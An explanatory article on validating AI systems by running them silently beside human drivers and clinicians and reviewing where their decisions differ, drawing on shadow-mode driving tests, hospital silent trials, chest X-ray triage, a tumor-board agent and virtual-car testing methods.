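# Mining disagreements between deployed AI and human behavior for safety signals

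## Running an AI silently beside people

Before letting an AI system drive cars or read medical scans, a carmaker or hospital can run it in the background while people do the job, and record what the system would have done. Engineers then compare its decisions with the people's and search the differences for signs of danger. People supply the comparison by doing their normal work, so collecting the data takes little extra effort. But a large fleet or a busy hospital produces far more differences than anyone can review, and only a few of them reveal a danger. Much of the effort therefore goes into finding those few and working out whether the person or the system was right.

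"Silent running" here means a stage in which an AI receives live inputs and records its decisions, but nobody acts on its output and the people who decide never see it. Carmakers tend to call this shadow mode, and hospitals call it a silent trial or silent deployment. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) defines silent deployment in much the same way, and adds that the system must work on new cases as they arrive, unlike in a test on old records.

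In a car, silent running means a person drives while the software receives the camera images it would use to drive. The software decides whether it would brake or steer, but it has no connection to the brakes or the wheel. If it would have braked and the driver kept going, the car can save the data from that moment for engineers to examine.

In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran commercial software at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester (trusts run public hospitals in England) during June and July 2024. The software checked 13,802 chest X-rays, all requested by family doctors, for up to 124 findings, such as a mass in the lung. Hospital staff could not see the results, and care went on as usual.

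From here on, a disagreement is a case in which the AI's recorded decision differs from the human's by more than a set tolerance. Braking a fraction of a second earlier than the driver, for example, may not count. A safety signal is a disagreement that, when examined, reveals a way the system could cause harm. The reference is the behavior or standard engineers compare the AI with. It is often the human's decision, but it can also be a later fact, such as a confirmed diagnosis.

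Keeping the output hidden protects patients and road users from an untested system. It also keeps the AI from affecting the outcomes used to judge it. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that once a warning leads to treatment, the treatment may prevent the outcome the model predicted, making a useful model look inaccurate. However, silent running cannot show whether people would do better with the AI's help. For example, *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent period in laboratory diagnosis can test accuracy, speed and technical reliability on incoming cases, but cannot directly establish that pathologists would have less work.

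### What a comparison can turn up

For example, a person might drive toward a pedestrian crossing at dusk while software runs silently in the car. A comparison of the driver's and the software's decisions can have five outcomes.

- The AI is wrong. The software would have braked hard for a shadow, with a truck close behind, and the driver rightly kept going.
- The human is wrong. The software would have braked for a pedestrian whom the driver noticed too late.
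- Both choices are acceptable. The driver eased past a parked van, and the software would have waited behind it until the road was clear.
- Both are wrong in different ways. The driver swerved into the next lane without looking, and the software would have continued straight at the obstacle.
- Both make the same mistake. Neither the driver nor the software detected a cyclist in the glare, and both kept going.

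The first four look the same in a raw log, each a difference between two decisions, so someone has to examine the case to learn which kind it is. Reviewers can't safely assume that the human was right. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI models extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies between the models and the staff who did the same job.

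A mistake that the driver and the AI both make is worse for the method because it produces no disagreement, so the car stores nothing for engineers to review. Sorting disagreements better can't recover these cases. How much this matters depends on how often people and machines fail on the same cases, a tendency known as correlated errors. Glare and darkness impair both cameras and eyes, so some overlap is likely.

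### Why most flagged cases are harmless

The Manchester figures illustrate three measures that apply to any search for uncommon events. The base rate is the share of all cases that are of the kind sought. Bramley and colleagues assumed, from earlier studies and audits, that 1% of the X-rays showed a detectable lung cancer, or 138 of the 13,802. With the settings the team finally chose, the software flagged 2,987 X-rays, and the team estimated that 132 of them showed cancer. Recall is the share of the cases sought that get flagged, here 132 of 138, or about 96%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are of the kind sought, here 132 of 2,987, or 4.4%.

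The software catches nearly every cancer in the count, but it raises about 22 false alarms for each one it finds. This is mostly because 99 X-rays in 100 show no cancer, so even a modest rate of false alarms among them means that false alarms far outnumber true finds. The team could trade missed cancers against false alarms by changing which findings triggered a flag.

| Findings that trigger a flag | X-rays flagged | Recall | Precision | Flagged X-rays per cancer found |
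|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.8% | 90.8% | 8.4% | 12 |
| 32 (chosen) | 21.6% | 95.9% | 4.4% | 23 |
| 41 | 37.9% | 97.3% | 2.6% | 39 |

The recall figure is better supported than the precision figure. The team measured recall on a separate group of 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, of whom the software flagged 1,229. Precision depends on the assumed base rate. If the true rate were 0.5%, precision would fall by half, to about 2.2%.

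The recall figure also has the same kind of blind spot. Bramley and colleagues left out cancers for which the original radiology report mentioned no abnormality, reasoning that moving those X-rays up the queue would not have changed the patients' care. That is reasonable for a tool meant to speed up reporting, but it means the 96% covers only cancers where a human reader had already noticed something, and omits any tumor that both the radiologist and the software overlooked.

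The same arithmetic applies to disagreements. If one in a hundred is a safety signal, reviewers will spend most of their time on harmless cases, even with a filter that catches nearly all the signals.

The signals call for different remedies depending on whether a case is rare or hard. The model handles rare cases badly because its training data held few like them, so more data helps. Hard cases, such as a pedestrian almost entirely hidden behind a van, stay ambiguous however much data there is. Researchers have developed methods for telling the two apart.

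### Tesla's two versions of shadow mode

The best-known early account of running an AI silently on the road came from Tesla, which announced new car hardware in October 2016 and said that Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, would at first run on it in shadow mode. According to Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’*, the cars would log when Autopilot would have acted and compare this with what the drivers did. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wanted to improve the software until it drove better than people, and statistics from the fleet would help persuade regulators that it did.

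CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) covers a presentation in which Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the narrower practice of testing a neural network in shadow mode before giving it any control. His example was a network that predicts whether a car in the next lane is about to cut in. A few seconds after each prediction, the software checks whether the car did move over.

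The 2016 version compares the AI with the driver, so each difference leaves open which of them was right. The cut-in test compares the AI's prediction with whether a vehicle actually cut in, which makes it easier to score because nobody has to judge anyone's driving. However, it covers only one skill, and a car could predict cut-ins almost perfectly and still respond to them badly.

Almost all of this comes from Tesla's own description, but there is some outside evidence. Electrek's 2017 article *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* reported that a hacker known as "verygreen" had found a network in the software that could recognize construction zones, and that several owners had noticed their cars uploading more data. These observations support the claim that Tesla ran vision software in the background and collected data from its fleet.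 They do not show that the cars compared the software's decisions with the drivers', which was Tesla's central promise in 2016. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported that by 2021 Tesla was describing a training set that had been through seven rounds of shadow mode.

### A silent trial of a kidney model

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine does not drain properly. In many infants the swelling goes away without treatment, but others have an obstruction that requires surgery. Doctors usually follow these children with repeated ultrasound scans for several years, and some children also undergo tests that involve a radioactive tracer or a catheter. The model used ultrasound images to estimate how likely a kidney was to be obstructed, which might spare some infants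 the invasive tests and bring others to surgery sooner.

The team's main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The model's AUC was 0.90 on kidneys held back from the original data. The team then ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020. Clinicians treated the children as usual, while a separate research group recorded the model's predictions and later collected the decisions about surgery. The model flagged all 523 of these patients' kidneys as obstructed, and its AUC was 0.50.

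The model flagged all 523 kidneys, so its recall was 100%, which shows that recall means little on its own. Surgeons had operated for 136 of them, so precision was 26%, the same as the base rate. The model and the clinicians disagreed on the other 387.

The researchers considered several possible causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old rather than 61, and the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, a difference that a doctor looking at the scans would have had little reason to care about. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85.

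That figure comes from the same patients whose data had exposed the fault, so it is weak evidence that the repair would last. For a better test, the team retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran it silently on a further 711 kidneys, where it reached 0.91. Recall was 96% or higher for boys, for girls and for each of three makes of ultrasound machine, although only six of the obstructed kidneys belonged to girls.

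The recovery was less complete than the AUC suggests. The team had set a low threshold for flagging a kidney because missing an obstruction does more harm than a false alarm. At that threshold, the final model still flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys, and by these figures only about one in five flagged kidneys had an obstruction.

The silent period exposed the fault before the model could affect any child's care, and the only loss was the researchers' time. If clinicians had seen the output in 2020, it would have pointed them toward surgery for every infant in the clinic. They might have ignored such an obviously broken tool, but a partial failure would have been harder to notice.

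The trial's reference standard also had a weakness. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, and they acknowledge that surgery depends partly on the surgeon's judgment and the family's wishes. If a surgeon wrongly decided not to operate and the model gave a low score, the trial counted that score as correct.

### How common the practice is

Silent running has become a standard recommendation in medicine. The Royal College of Radiologists (2024) lists testing in shadow mode among the steps for introducing an AI tool, and *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a February 2026 review, found that many sources advise it.

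Hospitals do follow the advice, though nobody seems to have counted how many. The largest program with a published evaluation is in England, where the national health service paid for chest-scan AI at 66 of its 124 acute hospital trusts. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) report that the tools were live in 43 trusts by June 2025. They list a period of shadow mode among the tasks local teams carried out beforehand, but don't say how many trusts ran one. Smaller projects give more detail. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a children's hospital that ran a model silently for six months, on 1,052 admissions, to see how well it predicted the length of each stay.

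The only figure for the United States is indirect. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 hospitals that use predictive models, which found that 61% of the hospitals check the models' accuracy on their own patients. Running a model silently is one of several ways to do that, so presumably fewer hospitals use it.

Published results are still scarce. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) screened 628 records for studies of how medical AI performs after development, and only 18 qualified. A handful of those, including the kidney trial, used silent running. They concluded that methods still vary and that no standard exists.

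The evidence is less clear for driving. The public accounts above cover only one company and end in 2021, so they don't show how many carmakers run silent comparisons in 2026 or what those comparisons have found.

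## Recording what the AI would have done

Before running an AI silently, a team has to decide what to store, when to compare the AI's decision with the human's, and how large a difference counts as a disagreement. These choices determine which cases reviewers will see.

### What to store

A useful record includes the input exactly as the software received it, the software's version and output, the human's decision, and the time of each. In the kidney trial, a log of scores alone would have shown that the model was failing, but not that the scans' file format was the cause.

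The team should store the model's score as well as its decision. If a model flags every patient above 0.5, a patient at 0.49 and one at 0.02 both appear in the log as "not flagged." Storing the scores lets the team try another threshold later without running the trial again.

Software that works in several steps needs a longer record. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes HemaGuide, a large-language-model agent that recommends treatments for blood cancers. HemaGuide logs each tool it uses, with the time and inputs, and each past case it retrieves, with a similarity score. A reviewer who finds an odd recommendation can then check whether the agent misread the patient's file or relied on a misleading past case.

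The AI's input must not reveal the human's decision. HemaGuide draws on more than 2,000 past cases, some of which could come from the patient under discussion, so the team excluded every document about that patient before evaluation runs. This kind of leak is harder to prevent in driving. Driving software often receives the car's own speed, and a falling speed reveals that the driver has started to brake. The software can then match the driver by continuing what the car is already doing.

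### When to compare

Some decisions come at a fixed time, such as a hospital committee's scheduled meeting, so the AI's recommendation only has to be ready beforehand. But a driver can brake at any moment, and two sensible decisions to brake will rarely fall in the same tenth of a second.

Suppose the software would brake for a pedestrian and the driver brakes 0.8 seconds later. A comparison at each instant records a disagreement lasting 0.8 seconds. If engineers count any braking within one second as a match, the disagreement disappears. But a car moving at 15 meters per second (54 km/h) covers 12 meters in 0.8 seconds, which can decide whether it hits someone. Treating the case as a match but storing the delay is safer, because engineers can still search for long delays near pedestrians.

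A window that is too long produces false matches. With a two-minute window, the software's braking for a pedestrian could match the driver's braking at the next traffic light. Hospitals face the same choice over longer periods. If a model flags a patient as getting worse and a doctor steps in three hours later, whether that counts as agreement depends on how fast the illness progresses.

### How large a difference counts

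When a decision is yes or no, the AI and the human either agree or disagree, and the tolerance is implicit in the threshold that turns the model's score into a yes. Continuous actions such as steering and braking need an explicit tolerance, because two drivers would almost never choose exactly the same values.

Many driving systems plan a path for the next few seconds, so engineers can log the distance between that path and the one the driver took. A more obvious method is to compare commands, for example by flagging any moment when the software's acceleration differs from the driver's by more than 1 m/s². But this catches many differences that have almost no effect on where the car goes. A difference of 3 m/s² changes the car's position by 6 centimeters if it lasts a fifth of a second and by 6 meters if it lasts two seconds.

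No single distance threshold for counting a disagreement suits every situation. Driving half a meter further to the right than the human did is harmless on an empty road but may cause a collision beside a cyclist. A tolerance that depends on what is nearby is harder to specify, but a fixed one will either send reviewers too many harmless cases or miss dangerous ones. A sensible minimum for the tolerance is the amount by which careful people usually differ from each other. If two doctors measuring the same tumor usually differ by 2 millimeters, a 1-millimeter difference between the AI and one of them is uninformative.

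Setting the tolerance for disagreement too high is a bigger problem in a car than in a hospital. A hospital can usually keep every case and change the tolerance later, but a car typically saves only the moments that exceed the tolerance, so engineers can't recover the rest. This favors starting with a low tolerance, even though a smaller share of the saved cases will then matter.

### Comparing free text

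Two doctors can write the same treatment plan in different words, and two plans can share nearly every word but differ in one dose. Counting shared words would give the wrong result in both cases, so someone has to compare what the plans mean.

Zoller and colleagues did this in a one-month silent trial at Heidelberg University Hospital. HemaGuide read the documents doctors had prepared for the tumor board, a meeting at which specialists decide on a patient's treatment. It produced its recommendation the day before the meeting, and the board decided without seeing it. The team kept 64 of 92 consecutive cases, leaving out those with too little diagnostic information, those that only presented images, and those in which the board's decision was only to enroll the patient in a clinical trial.

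Two hematologists independently compared each recommendation with the board's decision, and a third settled any differences between them. They scored each recommendation out of ten, with up to four points for the drugs and other agents, two for the aim of the treatment, and four for fitting the doses and risks to the patient. A score of eight or more counted as agreement.

HemaGuide agreed with the board in 53 of the 64 cases, or 82.8%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 90%. The two hematologists' ratings were fairly consistent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.795, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

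The headline figure doesn't show which kinds of mismatch the cutoff of eight counts as disagreement. A plan with entirely different drugs can score at most six, so it always counts as a disagreement, as does a plan with the right drugs and aim but no points for dosing. But a plan with full marks for drugs and dosing and none for the aim would reach eight and count as agreement, even if the board wanted to relieve symptoms and the agent was trying for a cure. This is unlikely, since the aim usually shapes the choice of drugs, but requiring a minimum score in each category would prevent it.

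The score distinguishes good recommendations from text that merely reads well. In a separate test on 15 cases, the team gave the same task to a language model without HemaGuide's guidelines, past cases or other tools. It averaged 4.1 points and never reached eight, while the full agent reached eight in 13 cases.

Zoller and colleagues also sorted the disagreements by type. In four of the 11 from the silent trial, HemaGuide had chosen a different drug regimen that was still consistent with the guidelines, which leaves seven to examine more closely. None of the 64 recommendations contained an invented drug or an invented fact about the patient, though two did in a separate test on 555 cases from a Munich hospital.

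Two specialists can read 64 pairs of plans, but this method would be too slow for a hospital that ran such an agent for years. The hospital would need a faster way to screen the pairs first, and would have to check that screening against specialists' ratings.

### When the two decisions part

The tumor board trial compared one recommendation with one decision, before treatment began. Driving is a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Once the driver and the software choose differently, the cameras record only what follows from the driver's choice, so there is no record of what the software's choice would have led to.

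Suppose a car is traveling at 15 m/s and a pedestrian is standing at the curb 28 meters ahead. The software would brake at 3 m/s² for two seconds and then hold its speed, but the driver doesn't brake.

| Time | Distance driven by the human | Distance the software would have driven | Gap | Difference in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 13.5 m | 1.5 m | 3 m/s |
| 2 s | 30 m | 24 m | 6 m | 6 m/s |
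| 3 s | 45 m | 33 m | 12 m | 6 m/s |
| 4 s | 60 m | 42 m | 18 m | 6 m/s |

After two seconds, the driver has passed the pedestrian, and the front camera shows a clear road. If the software had been driving, the car would be 6 meters farther back and 6 meters per second slower, with the pedestrian still 4 meters ahead. But the software receives images from where the driver has taken the car, so it now has no reason to brake. The log records a decision to slow down and then a decision to continue, but only the first responded to a situation the software would have faced.

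Other road users add to the problem. Suppose another car was following 15 meters behind at the same speed. If engineers replay the recording with the software's braking added, the following car closes to 9 meters after two seconds and hits the car in front 1.5 seconds later. The recorded driver didn't brake because the car in front never slowed down, but would almost certainly have braked if it had.

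The gap at first grows with the square of time, reaching ½*at*² after *t* seconds if the two accelerations differ by *a*. With a difference of 3 m/s², the positions are a meter apart after about 0.8 seconds. With a difference of 0.5 m/s², that takes two seconds. So a recording tests the software's first response to a situation fairly well, but its later responses less and less well.

Divergence can also hide a fault. Suppose the software always points the car one degree to the left of where the driver does. At 15 meters per second, that would carry the car sideways by about 26 centimeters every second, and out of a typical lane in three or four seconds. In silent running the driver keeps the car centered, so the log shows only a steady difference of one degree, which most tolerances would ignore. The danger depends on whether the software would correct the drift, which can't be determined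 from the log because the driver never lets the car drift.

Medicine has the same problem whenever treatment involves repeated decisions. If a model would have raised a drug dose at noon and the doctor waited, the patient's blood pressure at two o'clock reflects the doctor's choice. Reviewers also learn only how the patient fared under the doctor's decision, which makes it harder to tell which decision was right.

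### Do scores on recordings predict driving?

Engineers call a test on recorded data open-loop because the software's decisions don't affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the software controls a car, usually a simulated one, so each decision affects the situation it has to handle next. If divergence were a minor problem, software that did well on one kind of test would also do well on the other.

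In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla and colleagues tested whether a model's error on recorded driving predicts how well it drives. They measured how closely various models matched the recordings, then let the models drive in a simulator. The error did not reliably indicate how well a model drove, and two models with the same error could drive very differently. It became a better predictor when the researchers chose the recorded data and the error measure more carefully. Recordings are therefore useful for evaluating a model, but its average difference from a human driver is a poor measure of how well it drives.

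In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner and colleagues found a more striking mismatch between predicting human driving and being fit to drive. Their best model for predicting a human driver's path in recordings used only the car's own recent motion and the centerline of its route. It scored best because people mostly keep driving as they were, but it would be unfit to drive because it ignored all other traffic.

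Low average disagreement between the AI and human drivers in a log may only mean that most driving is uneventful. The informative cases are the few moments when a driver had to react to something, and these barely affect an average over millions of ordinary seconds.

This evidence is limited because both studies used simulated driving as the standard, and simulated traffic doesn't always behave like real traffic. The studies show that tests on recordings and tests in simulation disagree, which is reason enough not to rely on recordings alone, but a good result in a simulator doesn't prove that software will drive well on a road.

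### Giving the software a virtual car

Engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany developed Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO), which lets the software follow its own decisions for a short time without controlling the real car. Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner introduced the idea, and Cheng Wang later turned it into a working method.

The motive was the cost of road testing. Serious accidents are so rare that a carmaker would have to drive enormous distances to show that an automated car has fewer of them than human drivers do. *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (Wachenfeld, 2017) concludes that no company could afford to prove this by road testing before the cars were in mass use. It discusses VAAFO as a way to collect the missing data. Customers' cars already cover those distances, and a silent test in them adds no risk.

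*Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) describes a method in which a person or an earlier automated system drives the real car while a virtual car runs in software. The virtual car receives data from the real car's sensors, but its decisions control only its own movement, so its position and speed can differ from the real car's.

The sensors, however, measure everything from the real car's position, so the software has to convert each measurement to the virtual car's point of view. This is called a coordinate transformation. In the braking example, the virtual car is 6 meters behind the real one after two seconds, so a parked van detected 20 meters ahead of the real car is 26 meters ahead of the virtual one. Speeds must be converted too. A car in front that is keeping pace with the real car is pulling away from the virtual one at 6 meters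 per second.

The conversion becomes less trustworthy as the two cars move apart, so each virtual car has a limited lifetime. When it expires, the software discards that car and starts a new one from a fresh state. Wang calls the timing of these starts the birth cycle. If each virtual car lived for three seconds and a new one started every second, three would be running at once. A longer lifetime gives a slow drift out of the lane time to become visible, but the virtual car's surroundings become less realistic the longer it runs.

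While a virtual car is running, triggers select which moments to save. Wang bases these triggers on a criticality index, a number for how dangerous the virtual car's situation has become, rather than flagging every departure from the human driver. A virtual car can disagree with the driver without getting into danger, for example by choosing another lane on an empty road.

Wang's research page, *Verification and validation*, describes one measure of this kind, which uses acceleration and considers several evasive maneuvers. If a pedestrian is 15 meters ahead of a car moving at 15 meters per second, stopping in time would take braking of 7.5 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tires on a dry road. Moving 2 meters sideways before reaching the pedestrian would take about 4 m/s². A measure that considered only braking would rate a collision as nearly unavoidable, even if the driver could steer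 into a free lane.

A trigger may fire several seconds after the event that caused it. The car therefore records continuously into a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new data overwrites the oldest, and saves the contents when a trigger fires. Engineers can then see what led up to the trigger without the car having to store whole journeys.

In *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, Wang, Storms and Winner (2022) demonstrated the method on two simulated cases and one real one, and reported that the triggers could find critical situations while the car was driving. Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024) followed up in *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* by staging several encounters with crossing pedestrians, some more dangerous than others. They ran several virtual cars at once, each starting from a different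 state, so that one real drive could test a range of situations. This exposed dangerous cases they hadn't anticipated, especially ones in which the system was prone to detect objects that weren't there.

These demonstrations on a few chosen cases show that the method can find dangerous situations, but not how many it would miss across a fleet. Wang treats VAAFO as one of a family of safety tests, and spends part of the thesis working out which situations it can cover.

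Some of its limits follow from the design. Converting coordinates works for a list of detected objects, but it can't reveal objects the real sensors missed. If a van blocks the real car's view of a child, the virtual car won't detect the child either, even if its own view would have been clear. Other drivers also respond to the real car, not the virtual one, so the following car in the earlier example would still run into the virtual car from behind. Keeping the virtual car's lifetime short reduces both problems but doesn't remove them.

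In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Cao and colleagues tried to supply the missing views by generating artificial camera images of each recorded scene from other positions, headings and speeds. They tested the software on these images as well as the recorded ones, giving more weight to the artificial images closest to where the software would probably have ended up. Their scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best earlier method based on recordings. This method can test whether software can recover after drifting off course, though the scores were again checked against a simulator.

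### Why the people must not see the output

All these comparisons assume that the human decided independently. If doctors see the AI's suggestion first, some will adopt it, including when it is wrong. The log then shows agreement in the cases reviewers most need to find.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Many of the AI's errors would not have appeared in a log of disagreements because the radiologists had copied them.

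Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people stop following an AI once it becomes clearly unreliable. With an AI's help, 48 participants (30 practicing physicians and 18 final-year medical students) each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In fact, it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

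The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so anyone who followed it blindly would have scored zero, and the participants did not. But because there were only two possible answers, the 42% they got wrong all matched the AI's false suggestions. Some of those would have been mistakes anyway. Afterward, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

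In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong, and this mismatch may itself have confused people. But half of the participants, who saw the same mismatched pictures, answered once before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly over the experiment. The AI's suggestions then led these participants away from better judgments they had already made. Their final accuracy in the last block was 52%, below the 65% of the group that saw the AI's answer first.

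As a compromise, a hospital that wants to use an AI openly and still collect disagreements could therefore have doctors enter their own decision before the AI's answer appears, and log the AI's answer alongside that first entry for comparison. The first entries in the experiment were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they would have served as a reasonable reference. But the AI still had some influence on participants, who became less confident in their first answers as the experiment went on. Over months, doctors who doubt themselves more might start to decide differently even before they see the AI's answer. Running the AI silently avoids this risk, which the experiment couldn't assess with only ten cases per block.

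## How much a raw disagreement tells you

One of the largest reviews of disagreements between an AI and people comes from a trial of chest X-ray software at five English hospital trusts. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the software's findings with the radiology reports on 93,326 X-rays. The two differed on 28,261 (30%), and experienced reviewers examined 26,505 of these.

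The reviewers found nothing that needed action on 21,511 X-rays, or 81% of those they examined. On 672 (2.5%), they saw a possible lung cancer that needed a more detailed scan. These were not all human mistakes, since a radiologist could have reported the cancer but differed from the software about something else. The team knew of only a few definite errors by the person who reported the X-ray.

The reviewers found 4,994 X-rays with something to act on, and for 3,077 of those they recommended only follow-up by a family doctor. The paper's summary gives a higher figure, 6,750, which includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. The reviewers could also be wrong when they judged a case harmless. Doctors later diagnosed 57 lung cancers among the patients whose X-rays had seemed to need no action, though some of those tumors may not have been visible at the time.

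The radiologists in this trial could see the software's findings, so it was not silent running, and the 30% is probably too low.

### Harmless reasons to differ

Differences in driving style can fill a log with disagreements because they last for a whole journey. Suppose a driver stays three seconds behind the car in front and the software would stay two seconds behind. At 30 meters per second, the gaps are 90 and 60 meters. Both are reasonable, but a tolerance of 10 meters would flag every second of the trip. Engineers could instead compare the software with each driver's usual gap, but tailgating would then look normal for a driver who always follows too closely.

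Timing differences are also mostly harmless. A driver might change lanes 400 meters before an exit when the software would have waited until 300. But some are serious. When Codevilla and colleagues compared two models with similar errors on recorded driving, one completed most of its simulated trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A filter that discarded every timing disagreement would miss faults like this.

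Many situations also have several acceptable responses. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of unusual driving scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, allows for this. For some of the scenes, trained raters gave each of three possible paths a score out of ten. They took off two points for a path that was unsafe, illegal or late to react, and one for needless braking or slow progress. Software that follows any of the three closely enough gets that path's score, so it isn't penalized for choosing a good path that the recorded driver didn't take.

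To match a rated path at speeds above 11 meters per second, the software's path must be within 1 meter of it sideways and 4 meters lengthwise after three seconds. After five seconds, the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 meters. At walking pace, the limits are halved. Across 19 systems, distance from the recorded driver's path only roughly predicted the raters' scores. One system stayed closer to the recorded paths than most but scored worse than most.

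Sensor noise can create a disagreement when the two decisions were the same. If a car's satellite positioning drifts by a meter beside a tall building, the log shows the driver swerving and the software going straight, although both chose to go straight. Medical measurements vary too. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared software with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans, checking the number, size, type and location of any nodules (small spots in the lung). The two differed on 546 scans (84%), but on 206 of these the differences would not have affected the patient's care.

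The remaining 340 scans look more worrying, especially because a senior radiologist who reviewed the disagreements sided with the original report in all but two. However, the paper defines an important nodule as generally 6 millimeters or larger, while its examples of important misses include nodules of 4 and 2 millimeters. It may therefore overcount serious disagreements.

Finally, the person may know something the software doesn't. A driver who has heard about a road closure turns off early, while the software would have continued. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) suggests that such information helps explain why people still make most high-stakes predictions, although even simple formulas often beat experts. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) adds that experts can contribute this information even when their predictions are poor overall. A doctor with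 a worse record than the software may therefore still be right in a particular disagreement.

But some disagreements of this kind are safety signals. For example, if the driver stopped because of a siren and the software has no microphone, the software lacks information it needs.

### Large disagreements are not always the dangerous ones

In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) found evidence against shortening the list by starting with the largest differences. They let a driving model control a simulated car and measured how far its planned paths were from the path a human had taken. The median distance was 1.2 meters in trips that ended in a collision and 2.0 meters in trips the model completed. A list sorted by distance would have put many of the plans from failed trips near the bottom.

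Speed may explain part of this, since plans made at low speed cover less ground and have less room to differ. But plans could also be close to the human's path on average and still be too jerky for the car to follow. Smoothing the middle of each plan, while leaving its endpoint alone, changed the average distance from the human path by only 3 centimeters but raised the model's driving score from 23.1 to 39.6. With a second model, smoothing moved the plans 3 centimeters farther from the human path, and the score still rose from 27.8 to 37.3.

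Distance is also misleading when there are two good options. In one scene that Xu and colleagues describe, raters scored both staying in the lane and changing lanes. The software's path ran between the two at high speed and received the lowest possible score. If the recorded driver stayed in the lane, that path would be closer to the driver's path than a proper lane change.

Measures that score a plan's consequences seem to do better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared scores on recorded scenes with scores in simulated driving. A combined score for safety, progress and comfort ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as the simulator did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45. None of these scores rewards a system just for copying the driver. Eight systems are too few to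 say much about any single measure.

### How often qualified people disagree

Two doctors might disagree with each other as often as an AI disagrees with doctors, even if that rate is 18%. It is therefore useful to compare the AI's disagreement rate with the rate at which qualified people disagree on the same cases. If the AI differs from each of them much more often than they differ from each other, it is probably making mistakes they don't make, or following a different rule.

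How often an AI disagrees with a doctor is only a rough guide to how often the AI is wrong. Suppose two doctors each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong, and all errors are independent. The doctors disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. An AI that gets 5% wrong would disagree with either doctor in 14% of cases, and one that gets 15% wrong would do so in 22%. Tripling the AI's error rate raises the disagreement rate by only about half, because many of the disagreements come from the doctor's mistakes.

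It also matters which cases people disagree about. *Nuclear medicine technologists are able to accurately determine when a myocardial perfusion rest study is necessary* describes two physicians who judged whether patients needed a second heart scan. They disagreed on ten cases, and a third physician then sided with each of them five times. One of the original two judged all the scans again and changed 11 decisions, six of them on cases the pair had disagreed on. We would learn little about an AI from its disagreement with a doctor on one of those six cases, and more from a disagreement on a case where every physician gives the same answer.

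Hospitals can measure this by asking a second doctor to read a sample of the same scans. Driving is harder to measure because two people can't drive the same car through the same moment. Engineers can show a recording to several raters instead, but judging a video differs from driving.

### Cardiologists and an AI reading heart scans

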